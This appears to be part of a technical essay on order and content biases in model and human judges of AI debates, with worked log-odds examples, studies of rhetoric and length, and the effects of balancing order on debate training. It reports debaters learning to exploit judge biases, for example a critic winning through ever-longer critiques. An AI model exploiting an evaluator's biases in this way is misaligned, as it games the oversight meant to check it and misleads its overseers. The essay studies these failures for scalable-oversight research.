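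Swapping the order changed GPT-OSS-120b's verdict on 24% of pairs, while an identical repeat changed it on only 15%. Yet its two kinds of split were nearly equal, as pure noise would produce. The most likely explanation is that the order affected this judge in different directions on different pairs, so the effects cancelled in the totals. An experimenter who ran only the second check would have missed the order effect.

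Testing only for repeatability can be just as misleading, because a judge that always picks the first slot would pass perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 16 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but also had one of the strongest slot biases.

### Estimating the slot effect and subtracting it

If a judge's slot bias is stable, the experimenter can estimate it from many comparisons and correct each verdict for it. Two methods from 2026, BayesJudge and DIAL, do this with the additive model. As before, d is the judge's preference for answer X and b is its bias toward the first slot, so the log-odds for X are d + b when X is first and d − b when X is second.

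BayesJudge, by Zhang and colleagues, needs each model judge's verdict on every pair in both orders. It gives every pair its own preference and probability of a tie, and gives each judge a single slot effect across all pairs. The judge supplies only a letter, not a probability, so the method needs many pairs to estimate the size of the slot effect. When the researchers gave it only one order of artificial data, its estimate of that effect stayed wrong.

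They estimated the slot effects of three judges on pairs of summaries. Their parameter β is half of b, so the table shows 2β. A negative value means the judge favours the second slot.

| Judge | Estimated b | Second slot's share between equal answers, ignoring ties | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 55% | 38 pairs | 68 pairs |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 76% | 27 pairs | 273 pairs |
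| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 99% | 1 pair | 794 pairs |

Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively free of slot bias, and the range of plausible values for its estimate includes zero. But its splits, 68 of one kind and 38 of the other, suggest a small lean. If both kinds were equally likely and the pairs were independent, a division this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

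For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction changes how much evidence a verdict provides. Suppose X is equally likely to be better or worse by 1.0 in log-odds, and the judge reads it in the first slot. If the judge picks the second slot, as it nearly always does, the probability that X is better falls only from 50% to 49.5%. If the judge picks X despite its bias, the probability rises to 88%. Most of this judge's single verdicts therefore provide almost no evidence, even after the bias is subtracted.

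DIAL, by Cai and colleagues, doesn't require every pair to be judged in both orders. It gives each competitor one score per judge, instead of giving each pair a separate preference, and d is the difference between the two competitors' scores. The same competitors must therefore meet repeatedly, and their comparisons must include either a pair judged in both orders or a suitable loop, such as the one with the boiler room, the loft and the engine shed.

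DIAL needs few reversed comparisons. Its predictions stayed stable when Cai and colleagues kept all the comparisons in one order but only 5% of the reversed ones, in tests on three sets of human preferences with language models as the competitors. The estimated effects of position varied in size and direction across 21 judges. On the largest dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-Small 3.2 were among the five judges that changed their verdicts most often after a swap.

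DIAL suits a tournament in which the same debaters meet over many questions, but it is much less suitable for deciding which answer won a particular debate. The boiler room and the loft may never appear in another debate, so DIAL would have no other results to use in estimating their scores.

### Does the slot effect stay constant?

Both methods assume that a judge's slot bias is the same for every pair. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured slot bias across 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations. It differed considerably between judges and between tasks. It depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers, and only weakly on the length of the text.

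*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that GPT-4 tends to favour the first position and ChatGPT the second. Such differences between judges are no problem for the methods, because they estimate each judge's bias separately. Differences between tasks are more serious, because an estimate made on news summaries may be wrong for debates about a fire.

The finding about quality does not show that the slot effect b changes, because a constant b in log-odds already produces more splits between close answers. A constant b could also explain why Feng and colleagues found about 200% more inconsistency when answers were closer in quality.

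In the study of summaries, the pairs on which judges split were barely more similar than the rest, with average similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868. This is only weak evidence against a link between split verdicts and closeness in quality, because two summaries can use similar words and differ in accuracy, and nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases.

The same researchers found stronger evidence against a constant effect when they changed the prompt. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot twice on 52% of pairs and the second slot twice on 1%. With the article after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. Adding a tie option could also reverse which slot a judge favoured. With the summaries first, GPT-4o-mini chose the first slot in 37% of its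 verdicts when it had to pick a winner, and in 60% of its non-tie verdicts when it could also declare a tie. An estimate of b is therefore valid only for the prompt that produced it.

A slot effect can also vary from pair to pair under the same prompt. Cai and colleagues simulated this by letting the effect vary around each judge's average with a standard deviation of up to 1.0 in log-odds. The correlation between DIAL's rankings and the true ones fell only from about 0.98 to 0.93. The variation partly averaged out because many comparisons contributed to each score, which isn't the case for a verdict on one debate.

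### When an estimate can replace the second judgement

Suppose a judge's slot effect, measured in log-odds, averages 0.7 and varies between debates with a standard deviation of 0.5. The experimenter first has the judge read 100 debates in both orders, which is enough to estimate the average to within about 0.1. In later debates, the judge reads one order and reports a probability, and the experimenter subtracts the estimated average from the log-odds of that probability. The table shows how often the corrected result would contradict the judge's own preference.

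| Strength of the judge's preference | One reading in random order | One reading, corrected | Two readings, log-odds averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41% | 27% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The last column assumes that the slot has the same effect in both readings of a debate. The correction works well for clear preferences but leaves many errors when the answers are close. A larger pilot wouldn't help much, because it would better estimate the slot's average effect but wouldn't show its effect in the next debate.

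The correction also requires the judge's probabilities. If the judge reports only that the boiler room won from the first slot, the experimenter has no number to subtract 0.7 from. Verdicts alone are enough to correct an average or a ranking, because that requires knowing only how often each slot wins.

For a presentation swap with a model judge, the second reading usually takes so little compute that there is no good reason to replace it with an estimate. An estimate saves more in a sequential debate, where the alternative is to rerun the whole debate. But b then includes the real advantage of having heard the opponent, which depends on what the opponent said and may vary a lot from debate to debate.

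An experimenter with a tight budget could subtract the average order effect from every first reading and pay for a second reading only when the remaining preference is weak. With the figures above, a threshold of 1.0 in log-odds, or 73%, would catch most of the doubtful cases. In the mill debate, the first reading gave the boiler room log-odds of 1.0. Subtracting the average effect of 0.7 leaves 0.3, which is well below the threshold, so the insurer should pay for the second reading.

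## Why does swapping leave a bias towards one answer's content in place?

Suppose the insurer pays for the second reading, and the two readings together favour the boiler room by 0.3 in log-odds. The slot no longer affects that figure, but the engineering vocabulary in the boiler-room speeches still may. The vocabulary stays with those speeches when the experimenter swaps the slots, so it can impress the judge in either slot.

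### A term that keeps its sign

Until now, d has stood for the judge's whole preference between two answers. We can split it in two. Let d be only the part that the evidence supports, measured in favour of the true answer. Let c be the content bias, which is positive when it favours the true answer and negative when it favours the false one. (In the comparison of debaters M and N, c covered everything that helped an answer, including its evidence. Here it is the bias alone.) With b as the pull of the first slot, the log-odds for the true answer are

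true answer first: d + c + b

true answer second: d + c − b

and their average is d + c. The swap reverses the sign of b because the true answer has changed places. The sign of c stays the same because the debaters' words have not changed.

In a debate with d = 1, c = −1.5 and b = 2, the log-odds for the true answer are 1.5 (a probability of 82%) when it comes first and −2.5 (8%) when it comes second. The average of the log-odds is −0.5, so the judge picks the false answer. Averaging the probabilities gives the true answer 45%, so the verdict is the same. A judge with neither bias would have given it 73%.

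The second reading lowers accuracy here, because with a single reading in random order the judge would have picked the true answer half the time.

Rerunning the debate is no more dependable. The new speeches may contain less jargon, which would change the size of c, but the experimenter has no reason to expect its sign to change. Swapping which answer each debater defends helps only if the bias comes from one debater's style, because that style would then benefit the other answer.

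### Bias that has nothing to do with the truth

Content bias can average out to zero over many questions and still make many verdicts wrong. Suppose d is 1 on every question and the experimenter has removed the slot bias. In each debate, one debater has a confident tone, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds of that debater's answer, and the confident debater has the true answer on half of the questions. The log-odds for the truth are then 2.5 on those questions and −0.5 on the rest. Their average is 1.0, the same as without the bias, but the judge's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

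If the judge read the debate only once, in random order, a slot bias of 1.5 would have the same effect, but the experimenter could remove it by averaging the two orders. The confident tone favours the same side in either order, so averaging does not remove its effect.

A *truth-correlated error* tends to favour false answers over true ones, or the reverse, across questions. It also shifts the average. For example, debaters with false answers might rely more on tone because they have less evidence. The table shows 100 questions with d = 1 and a content bias of 1.5 in one direction or the other.

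| Content bias | Average log-odds for the truth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 100% |
| Favours the truth on 50 questions, the false answer on 50 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Favours the truth on 25, the false answer on 75 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Favours the truth on 75, the false answer on 25 | 1.75 | 75% |

In the last row, the judge is on average more confident in the correct answer than an unbiased judge would be, but it still gets a quarter of the questions wrong. Such a bias could raise accuracy if the evidence favored the wrong answer on some questions. Here the evidence always favors the correct answer, so any content bias strong enough to change a verdict makes that verdict wrong.

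### When the slot helps one answer more than the other

Slot and content can also interact. A speech full of technical terms might gain a lot from coming first, because the judge then thinks about the whole debate in those terms, while a plain speech gains little. Let the first slot add f to the true answer when the true answer is there, and g to the false answer when the false answer is there. The two readings are

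true answer first: d + c + f

true answer second: d + c − g

and the average is d + c + (f − g)/2. Half of the difference between the two bonuses remains.

Suppose d = 0.5, c = 0, f = 0.4 and g = 2.0. The readings are 0.9 and −1.5, which average −0.3, so the judge picks the false answer even though the evidence favours the truth and the judge has no content bias that acts equally in both slots. From the two readings alone, the experimenter would infer a slot bias of 1.2 and a preference of 0.3 for the false answer, and could not detect the mistake.

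The experimenter would have to vary the speeches as well as their order to find out whether position and style interact. A judge could read a plain and a technical version of the false side's case, each in both orders. If the technical version gains more from going first than the plain one does, position and style interact.

### What agreement between the two orders means

In the additive model, the two verdicts agree when the judge's total preference for either answer, d + c, is stronger than the slot bias. Leaving noise aside, agreement therefore means that the slot didn't decide the verdict. But the experimenter can't tell from agreement how much of the preference came from the evidence. The next table keeps d at 1 and b at 2.

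| Content bias c | True answer first | True answer second | The two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | Split, with an average that favours the truth |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | Split, with an average that favours the false answer |
| −4 | −1 | −5 | Both choose the false answer |
| +1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Both choose the truth |

The judge with the worst content bias (third row) passes the consistency test, while the judge with no content bias (first row) fails it. An experimenter who discards split verdicts would therefore discard the debate that the judge understood correctly and keep the one in which the bias outweighed the evidence.

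In an extreme case, a judge that always picks the longer speech would pick the same speech before and after the swap whenever the lengths differ, whatever the speeches said. Measuring a content bias therefore requires a different kind of swap that moves the suspected feature from one side to the other.

### The detective-story experiment

Liu and colleagues made that kind of swap in their detective-story study of October 2026. They used four short mysteries with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had also thought guilty. The two sides took turns, each giving a retelling of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The human judges read only the debate, not the original story.

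Each story had one plain debate. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal, leaving the retelling and the opponent's speeches alone. They used four kinds of rhetoric:

- *Anchoring*: the speaker kept returning to one early fact and weighed everything else against it.
- *Fallacies*: the speaker used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations.
- *Jargon*: the speaker described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
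- *Verbosity*: the speaker made a longer case.

With two versions of each kind for each side, every story had 16 manipulated debates and one plain one, or 68 debates in all.

The analysis covers 369 of the 400 participants, leaving out 29 who read too fast and two who couldn't say what had happened in the story. Each person judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for identifying the culprit. People chose the side that spoke first in 66.9% of debates when that side had the rhetoric, and in 49.7% when its opponent did. The reported shift towards the manipulated side, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is half of that gap, just as b is half of the difference between two readings in opposite orders.

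All four kinds of rhetoric moved people in the same direction, by between 7.1 points for fallacies and 11.1 for verbosity. Only 72 to 76 people saw each kind, too few to establish an effect for any one of them. The verbosity figure is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches added a second reason with its own facts, so people may have been responding to the extra evidence rather than the length.

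The researchers also selected the manipulated debates for their effect on six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points are therefore good evidence that rhetoric can sway people in a debate, but a poor estimate of how far an ordinary amount of jargon would sway them.

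Each kind of rhetoric appeared equally often for the debater who accused the culprit and for the opponent, so this was a content bias unrelated to the truth. Average accuracy therefore stayed about the same, at 51.4% in the plain debates (37 of 72 people) and 51.5% in the manipulated ones (153 of 297), and anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the rhetoric had no effect. Accuracy held steady here, unlike in the worked example, because these judges were already close to chance and had about as much to gain when the rhetoric favoured the truth as they had to lose when it didn't.

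Noticing the rhetoric made people resist it without making them more accurate. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read a manipulated debate, but their accuracy was 52%, against 51% for the others. Distrusting a side because of its style helps only when that side is wrong, and here it was wrong half the time. Nearly half of the people who read a plain debate also reported some biased arguing, so a general warning to watch for rhetoric might make judges suspicious of honest speeches too.

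The effect of rhetoric may also depend on speaking order. In the plain debates, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time. Rhetoric didn't help the first speaker, whose share was 67% with it, but it raised the second speaker's share from 29% to 50%. If that pattern is real, a manipulated answer would gain much more from its style when it came second, and averaging the two orders would leave about half of that gain in place. But only 72 people read plain debates, so chance could account for much of the pattern.

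### Did the first speaker have an advantage?

In the same study, people were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues consider this a substantial order effect. They argue that they could estimate it without confounding because the culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two.

However, all 17 debates about each story used the same order. The table shows how the stories differed. Its accuracy column covers the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The readers column gives the culprit's share of the "guilty" votes that visitors to the mystery website cast for the two suspects after reading the full story.

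| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Accuracy after the debate | Readers' votes for the culprit | Model judges correct on the plain debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| The diamond necklace | First | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| The leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |

The trophy and briefcase stories had the same speaking order, yet their accuracies differ by 22 points, as much as the supposed effect of order. The reported p-value, below 0.001, treats 369 people as separate tests of speaking order, but order varied only between the four stories. Even if order made no difference, the two stories with the highest accuracy would both have the culprit's accuser first in one of the six ways to choose which two stories get that order.

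The last two columns count somewhat against the idea that the first two stories were easier. Readers found the culprit about equally often in both pairs of stories. The six screening models did slightly worse on the pair in which people did better, getting 5 of 12 verdicts right, compared with 8 of 12 on the other pair. But readers had the whole story, while judges had only the facts that the debaters selected, and the models may have had a slot bias of their own. A first-speaker advantage remains plausible, but nobody can estimate its size from these four stories. In debates run by Khan and colleagues, who randomized the order of the answers for each person, human judges showed very little slot bias.

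This uncertainty doesn't affect the 8.6 points, because each side had the rhetoric in turn for every story. The question about order would also be fairly easy to settle. Each model wrote from a fixed plan and replied to a set statement of the opponent's case, without seeing the opponent's wording. So an experimenter could probably reverse the two speeches within each stage and show the result to new judges, without rerunning the debates.

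### What the judge believes beforehand

Some content bias comes from the judge rather than the speeches. A judge who already believes that most mill fires start in boiler rooms will favour the boiler room in both orders. The belief may be reasonable, but it becomes a bias if the judge gives it too much weight relative to the evidence in the debate.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected human judges by their beliefs about COVID-19, recruiting 34 people with mainstream views and 34 with sceptical ones. They asked the judges whether specific claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, a judge questioned two AI debaters over three rounds. In others, the judge questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the correct answer half the time.

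Debate raised accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, from 64% to 71% in the mainstream group and from 62% to 69% among the sceptics. The single adviser lowered it from 63% to 56% in the mainstream group but raised it from 59% to 64% among the sceptics. Debate was much less effective for judges who were confident in a wrong answer. Among judges who began with a wrong answer and little confidence in it, 62% changed to the right one after the debate, compared with 33% of those who began wrong and at least 70% confident.

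Averaging the log-odds of judges with different beliefs can cancel content bias by the same algebra as the presentation swap. Suppose d = 1, and one judge's beliefs add 1.5 for the true answer while another's subtract 1.5. Their log-odds are 2.5 and −0.5, which average to 1.0, so the content bias is gone. This requires the two biases to be about equal and opposite on the question being judged. If both judges are impressed by jargon, averaging leaves that bias in place.

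The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Rahman and colleagues also gave a model judge, GPT-4o, personas with the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. Its accuracy in debates was 78.5% when the debaters knew about the personas and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 69.8% without a persona. These results suggest that a judge's assigned outlook matters, but the judges worked alone, so the results don't show whether a panel of opposed judges would do better still.

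A judge may also have beliefs about the AI system itself. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people used a chatbot to help them answer difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The researchers told them that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

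Reading both arguments made people defer less. Their log-odds moved towards the chatbot's own answer by 1.07, compared with 1.60 for those who had not read them, and they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The two groups scored 73% and 69%, and the chatbot alone would have scored 75%.

Trusting a system that is right three times out of four is a truth-correlated error of the helpful kind. It pushes a judge towards the truth on most questions, so weakening that trust brings no automatic gain. The same trust would be far more dangerous if the system were usually right but wrong on the questions that mattered most. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as one with neutral beliefs who does not know which side the untrusted model favours. Exchanging the slots would not hide the model's preference, but an experimenter can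 hide it by assigning the answers and not telling the judge what the model would have said on its own.

Model judges can have similar leanings. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge debates between people on a public website, where one side argued for a proposition (Pro) and the other against it (Con). In their balanced set of 1,300 debates, each side opened equally often and won the audience's vote equally often. Both models favoured the side listed second in the instructions and the side that spoke last. They also favoured some labels for the sides over others.

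When the researchers then shuffled both the positions and the labels, GPT-3.5 still leaned towards Pro, and GPT-4 did so less clearly. They suggested that GPT-3.5 tended to agree with whatever proposition was under debate. Shuffling can't cancel this leaning because it doesn't change which answer is Pro and which is Con. One possible remedy is to reword the question for half of the judges. Half could consider whether the fire began in the boiler room, and the other half whether it began somewhere else, so that the same answer is Pro in one version and Con in the other. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and a current judge might have a different leaning or none.

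### Length and word limits

Length is the most studied content bias in model judges, and one of the few that an experimenter can limit without knowing the right answer. Khan and colleagues became concerned about it when they tried to improve their debaters by having another model criticise each draft. The revised arguments won more often but were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether better arguments or extra length had persuaded the judge.

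They tested this by having debaters write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and compete in a tournament. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, ratings rose with length. This isn't a bias by itself, since longer arguments can contain more evidence, but the researchers concluded that their judges favoured length even when the arguments were worse. So in addition to judging each debate in both orders, they asked for 100 words per argument and rejected any outside the range of 70 to 150.

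*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* shows why both remedies are needed. Four model judges compared pairs of news summaries in both orders. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, even though the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Swapping the order could not correct this, because it does not change the length of either summary.

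The researchers then enforced a length limit. The four models that wrote the summaries had come within 10% of the requested length in only 7% to 60% of their first drafts, so a program counted the words and sent each summary back until it fit. The longer summary's share of wins dropped from 74% to 57%, and the average gap between winner and loser shrank to about one word. Some of the drop may reflect information that the summaries lost or gained in revision. A single extra word is unlikely to explain why longer summaries still won 57% of the time, so other differences probably went along with length.

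*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and lengthened answers without changing their meaning. The added words swayed the judges even more than a change of order did. This preference for length is a bias, because the longer answers contained nothing new.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve model judges with people on the same pairs of answers. The models chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the people 60.2%. In judgments of overall quality, models and people chose the longer answer at nearly the same rate when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length. When one was at least twice as long, the models chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Longer answers also differed in content, so this gap can't be attributed entirely to length.

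That pattern suggests that a word limit should keep the two sides' speeches similar in length as well as short. Khan and colleagues allowed 70 to 150 words, so one speech could be more than twice as long as its rival. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, stayed close to 100 words, so the gap would rarely have been that large. The wide range would matter more in a match between a model that keeps to its target length and one that doesn't.

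Not every judge needs a strict limit on length. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) randomized the order of the responses, and the longer one won only 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. An experimenter can check for a length bias by counting how often the longer speech wins, although a high figure might also mean that better cases take more words. If they do, a strict limit may prevent the debater with the true answer from explaining it fully.

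### Limiting what debaters can say

Word limits control how much a debater writes, but not how they write it. Khan and colleagues also tried restricting debaters to direct quotations from the story, which a program checked against the text. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and it was least accurate with arguments alone. A debater with the false answer could lie more easily without quotations, and had few opportunities to make a weak case sound strong when limited to them.

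Acting on content has stronger evidence behind it than most of the other remedies, because this experiment changed the speeches and measured accuracy directly. The researchers still kept the arguments in their main experiments, since people find a debate easier to follow with them. A list of quotations would also be of limited use in the mill debate, because the judge needs someone to explain that the hoist shaft could have carried smoke from the loft to the boiler-room door. That explanation leaves room for rhetoric.

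Checking quotations helps only if the judge pays attention to the results. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to trust them. An experimenter could delete those quotations before the judge reads the speeches.

Telling judges to focus on physical evidence is a less certain remedy. In the detective-story study, people who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. However, physical evidence came up mostly in the two stories with the highest accuracy. In the necklace story, where heel marks revealed the culprit, people who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases. In the quarterback story, they did slightly worse than the rest. Relying on physical evidence didn't protect people from rhetoric either. When one side had been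 manipulated, people who relied on physical evidence chose that side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone who gave an explanation.

A model judge may also favour speeches written by itself or by a related model. *PRIMEAPE* found this self-preference was largest on overall quality, at 5.7 points, and smallest on safety, at 1.7. It can't favour either side in self-play, as Khan and colleagues noted about their own debates. In a match between different models, the experimenter can use a judge unrelated to either. Neither self-play nor an unrelated judge affects a preference for length or jargon, so experimenters still have to test for other content biases.

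## Does balancing the order change what debaters learn in training?

A content bias can do more damage in training, because debaters can learn to exploit it as training reinforces the kinds of speech that earn higher rewards. Balancing the order makes the contest fair to both debaters and can make the reward less noisy, but it doesn't change which speeches impress the judge.

### The same expected reward with more noise

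Suppose debater M's reward is the probability the judge gives to M's answer, and the judge is the one from the earlier example, with d = 1 for M's case and a slot bias of b = 2. We ignore content bias for now.

If the judge reads both orders and the trainer averages the two probabilities, M's reward is 0.611. If the judge reads only one order, chosen at random, the reward is 0.953 or 0.269 with equal probability. The expected reward is still 0.611, but each reward is 0.342 above or below it, which adds a variance of 0.342², or about 0.117.

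This noise is large compared with the improvements that training has to detect. If a revised speech raises d by 0.1, the expected reward rises by 0.012. A trainer who tested the old and new speeches in separate random orders would need about 1,600 debates with each speech to bring the standard error from the slots down to the size of the improvement.

Trainers who already collect several votes per debate can remove the slot noise without extra calls to the judge by splitting the votes evenly between the two orders. Kenton and colleagues (2026) took eight votes per debate. When the speeches can be reordered, four of those votes could be taken in each order. If each vote goes to M with the probabilities above, the average of the eight has a variance of 0.015 with this split and 0.132 with all eight in one randomly chosen order.

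Slot noise also matters less when the trainer compares alternative speeches in the same slot. In the 2024 experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, a debater wrote two speeches at each turn, and the debate continued separately from each. Each speech's score was the judge's confidence at the end of its debate, and the debater learned to prefer the higher-scoring speech. Suppose one speech gives M a lead of 1.5 in log-odds and the other a lead of 1.0. If both appear in the same slot, the better speech always scores higher. If a separate coin toss decides the slot for each, the worse speech gets the favoured slot and the better one the other slot in a quarter of pairs. In those pairs, the worse speech scores 95% and the better one 38%.

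The method of Arnesen and colleagues turns the gap between two speeches' scores into a target, the probability with which the debater should prefer one speech to the other. For this pair, the average target for the better speech is 61% if the two speeches share a random order, about the same as if the judge reads both orders. It drops to 56% if each speech gets its own random order. The expected rewards are the same in all three designs, but the target isn't a linear function of the rewards, so extra noise can also move the average target closer to 50%. Arnesen and colleagues describe the order in the judge's transcripts only as random, so it's unclear from their description which of these designs they used.

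### How slot bias weakens the reward for a better speech

Averaging the two orders removes the noise, but the bias still changes how much a debater's reward rises when its speech improves, which affects what it learns. This rate is the slope of the reward in d, which equals p(1 − p) for a probability p. An unbiased judge gives M 73.1% at d = 1, so the slope is 0.197. With b = 2, the slope is 0.045 in the first slot and 0.197 in the second, for an average of 0.121.

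The loss comes from the favoured slot, where M already has 95% and a better speech can gain very little. Random order gives the same average slope because it gives the same expected reward. The next table keeps b at 2 and varies the strength of M's case.

| Strength of M's case, d | Slope with an unbiased judge | Slope averaged over both orders, b = 2 | Extra variance with one random order |
|---|---|---|---|
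| 0 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.121 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.134 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.102 | 0.017 |

In close debates, the biased judge gives less than half of the normal reward for an improvement. In one-sided debates, it gives more than the normal reward, because the result stays in doubt when the stronger debater has the unfavoured slot. With b = 2, the two rewards are equal when an unbiased judge would give M 84% or 16%.

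Hard verdicts can remove the slope altogether. If this judge always picks the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, the average of its two verdicts is one half for every d between −2 and 2, so M would gain nothing from improving a speech within that range.

A trainer who has both readings can avoid the loss by averaging their log-odds and then converting the average to a probability. Under the additive model, this restores the unbiased judge's slope of 0.197. Using the log-odds as the reward would also avoid the loss, even with one random order, but the slot would then add a variance of b², or 4, to the reward.

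Arnesen and colleagues compared several kinds of reward, though for a different reason. The debater trained on log-odds won 71% of its debates against one trained only on which of two speeches scored higher, but only 42% against one trained on the judge's plain confidence. Their judge may have had little slot bias. If so, log-odds would have had no slope to restore.

### A fair contest with the same judge

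Exchanging the debaters' slots makes an unfair game fair without changing how anyone should play it. Game theorists call this symmetrizing a game, and David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker wrote about it in 1950. In chess, for example, White has an advantage, so two players can settle a match fairly by playing one game with each colour, and this doesn't change which openings are good for White.

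The proof for debate takes a few lines. Let J(x, y) be the expected reward of the debater in the first slot when that debater uses strategy x and the opponent in the second slot uses y. The opponent gets 1 − J(x, y). Each debater knows its slot, so it needs a strategy for each. M has x₁ for the first slot and y₁ for the second, and N has x₂ and y₂. A coin toss decides who goes first, so M's expected reward is

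½ J(x₁, y₂) + ½ [1 − J(x₂, y₁)]

M's first-slot strategy appears only in the first term, and its second-slot strategy only in the second. M can therefore choose the two separately, and its best x₁ against y₂ is the same as if M always went first. The same is true of N.

In an equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. The balanced game is in equilibrium exactly when x₁ against y₂ and x₂ against y₁ are both equilibria of the original game. Balancing therefore leaves equilibrium play in each slot unchanged. Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium of the original game gives the first slot the same expected reward, v. Each debater then expects

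½ v + ½ (1 − v) = ½

The contest is fair to both debaters with any judge. If v is 0.9 because the judge favors opening speakers, the opening speaker wins 90% of the time, but each debater's expected score is still one half. The proof doesn't depend on which answer is true, so it can't show that the verdicts are accurate.

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single model learned to play both the solver, Alice, and the critic, Bob, with instructions that specified its role. The judge's rewards for Alice and Bob always added up to 1, so the model's average reward from the judge over both roles was one half, regardless of how well the judge did.

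Taking turns as Alice and Bob did not stop the model from exploiting the judge's bias towards verbosity. In early runs without a limit on the length of critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to add word limits to make the two roles competitive.

The proof also assumes that a debater can improve at one role without affecting the other. This may not hold for a single model, because both roles use the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Kenton and colleagues note that learning to play Alice may interfere with learning to play Bob, and that separate weights for each role would double the memory needed.

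### Debaters that do not know their slot

If M can't tell which slot it has, it must use one strategy z₁ in both, and N must use z₂. M's expected reward becomes

½ [J(z₁, z₂) + 1 − J(z₂, z₁)]

This is the balanced score used earlier to combine the two orders. The debaters now learn one way of arguing, which has to do well on average across the judge's two readings.

The difference matters when a trick works in only one slot. Suppose the loft's debater ends with "the other side has no answer to this". If the speech comes second, the judge reads nothing after the boast, and it adds 1.5 to the debater's log-odds of winning. If the speech comes first, the judge reads the other side's case next, and the boast lowers the log-odds by 2.0. Between equal debaters with no other slot bias, the boast raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82% in the second slot and lowers it to 12% in the first.

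Debaters that know their slot learn to boast only when they go second. The second slot then wins 82% of the time, even though the contest between the two debaters is fair. A debater that doesn't know its slot would win only 47% of the time by boasting, so it learns not to boast.

If the slot simply adds a constant to the log-odds, knowing the slot matters less. The speech that most improves the log-odds in one slot also does so in the other, so debaters should learn to write it whether or not they know their slot. Gambles are an exception. Suppose a debater can make a bold claim that adds 1.5 to the log-odds or subtracts 1.5, with equal chances. With b = 2 and equal cases, the claim raises the debater's chance of winning in the unfavoured slot from 12% to 20%, but lowers it in the favoured slot from 88% to 80%. A debater that knows its slot therefore learns to gamble in the unfavoured slot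 and play safe in the favoured one. For a debater that doesn't know its slot, the two effects cancel.

A debater's slot can be hidden from them only in simultaneous debates, since the second speaker in a sequential debate can see that the opponent has already spoken. The prompts also have to conceal the slot, as Khan and colleagues' prompts did.

The prompts in the Arnesen experiment put a debater's own speech first, but they included both debaters' names, and in a published transcript the debaters call each other Debater A and Debater B. A debater could tell from its name whether the judge saw its speech first if Debater A always came first on the judge's page, but not if the coin toss moved the speeches without changing the names.

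### What pays in both orders

We can now add content bias back as c, the bias in M's favour. Because c keeps its sign when the debaters swap slots, the balanced reward depends on d and c only through their sum, so it has the same slope in each. At d = 1, c = 0 and b = 2, adding 0.1 to the log-odds earns M an extra 0.012, whether M does it with a well-chosen quotation or with engineering vocabulary.

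Balancing removes the reward a debater gets for its place in the order, which it can't choose. Training still rewards any tactic, good or bad, that sways the judge in both orders. Which tactics the debater learns first depends on how easy they are to produce and how well the opponent can answer them.

Some results in the study by Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks can be easier to learn than good arguments. They trained a critic that had access to the right answers. It learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, so having the answers didn't make the judge easy to persuade. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy, or too reluctant to change its first assessment.
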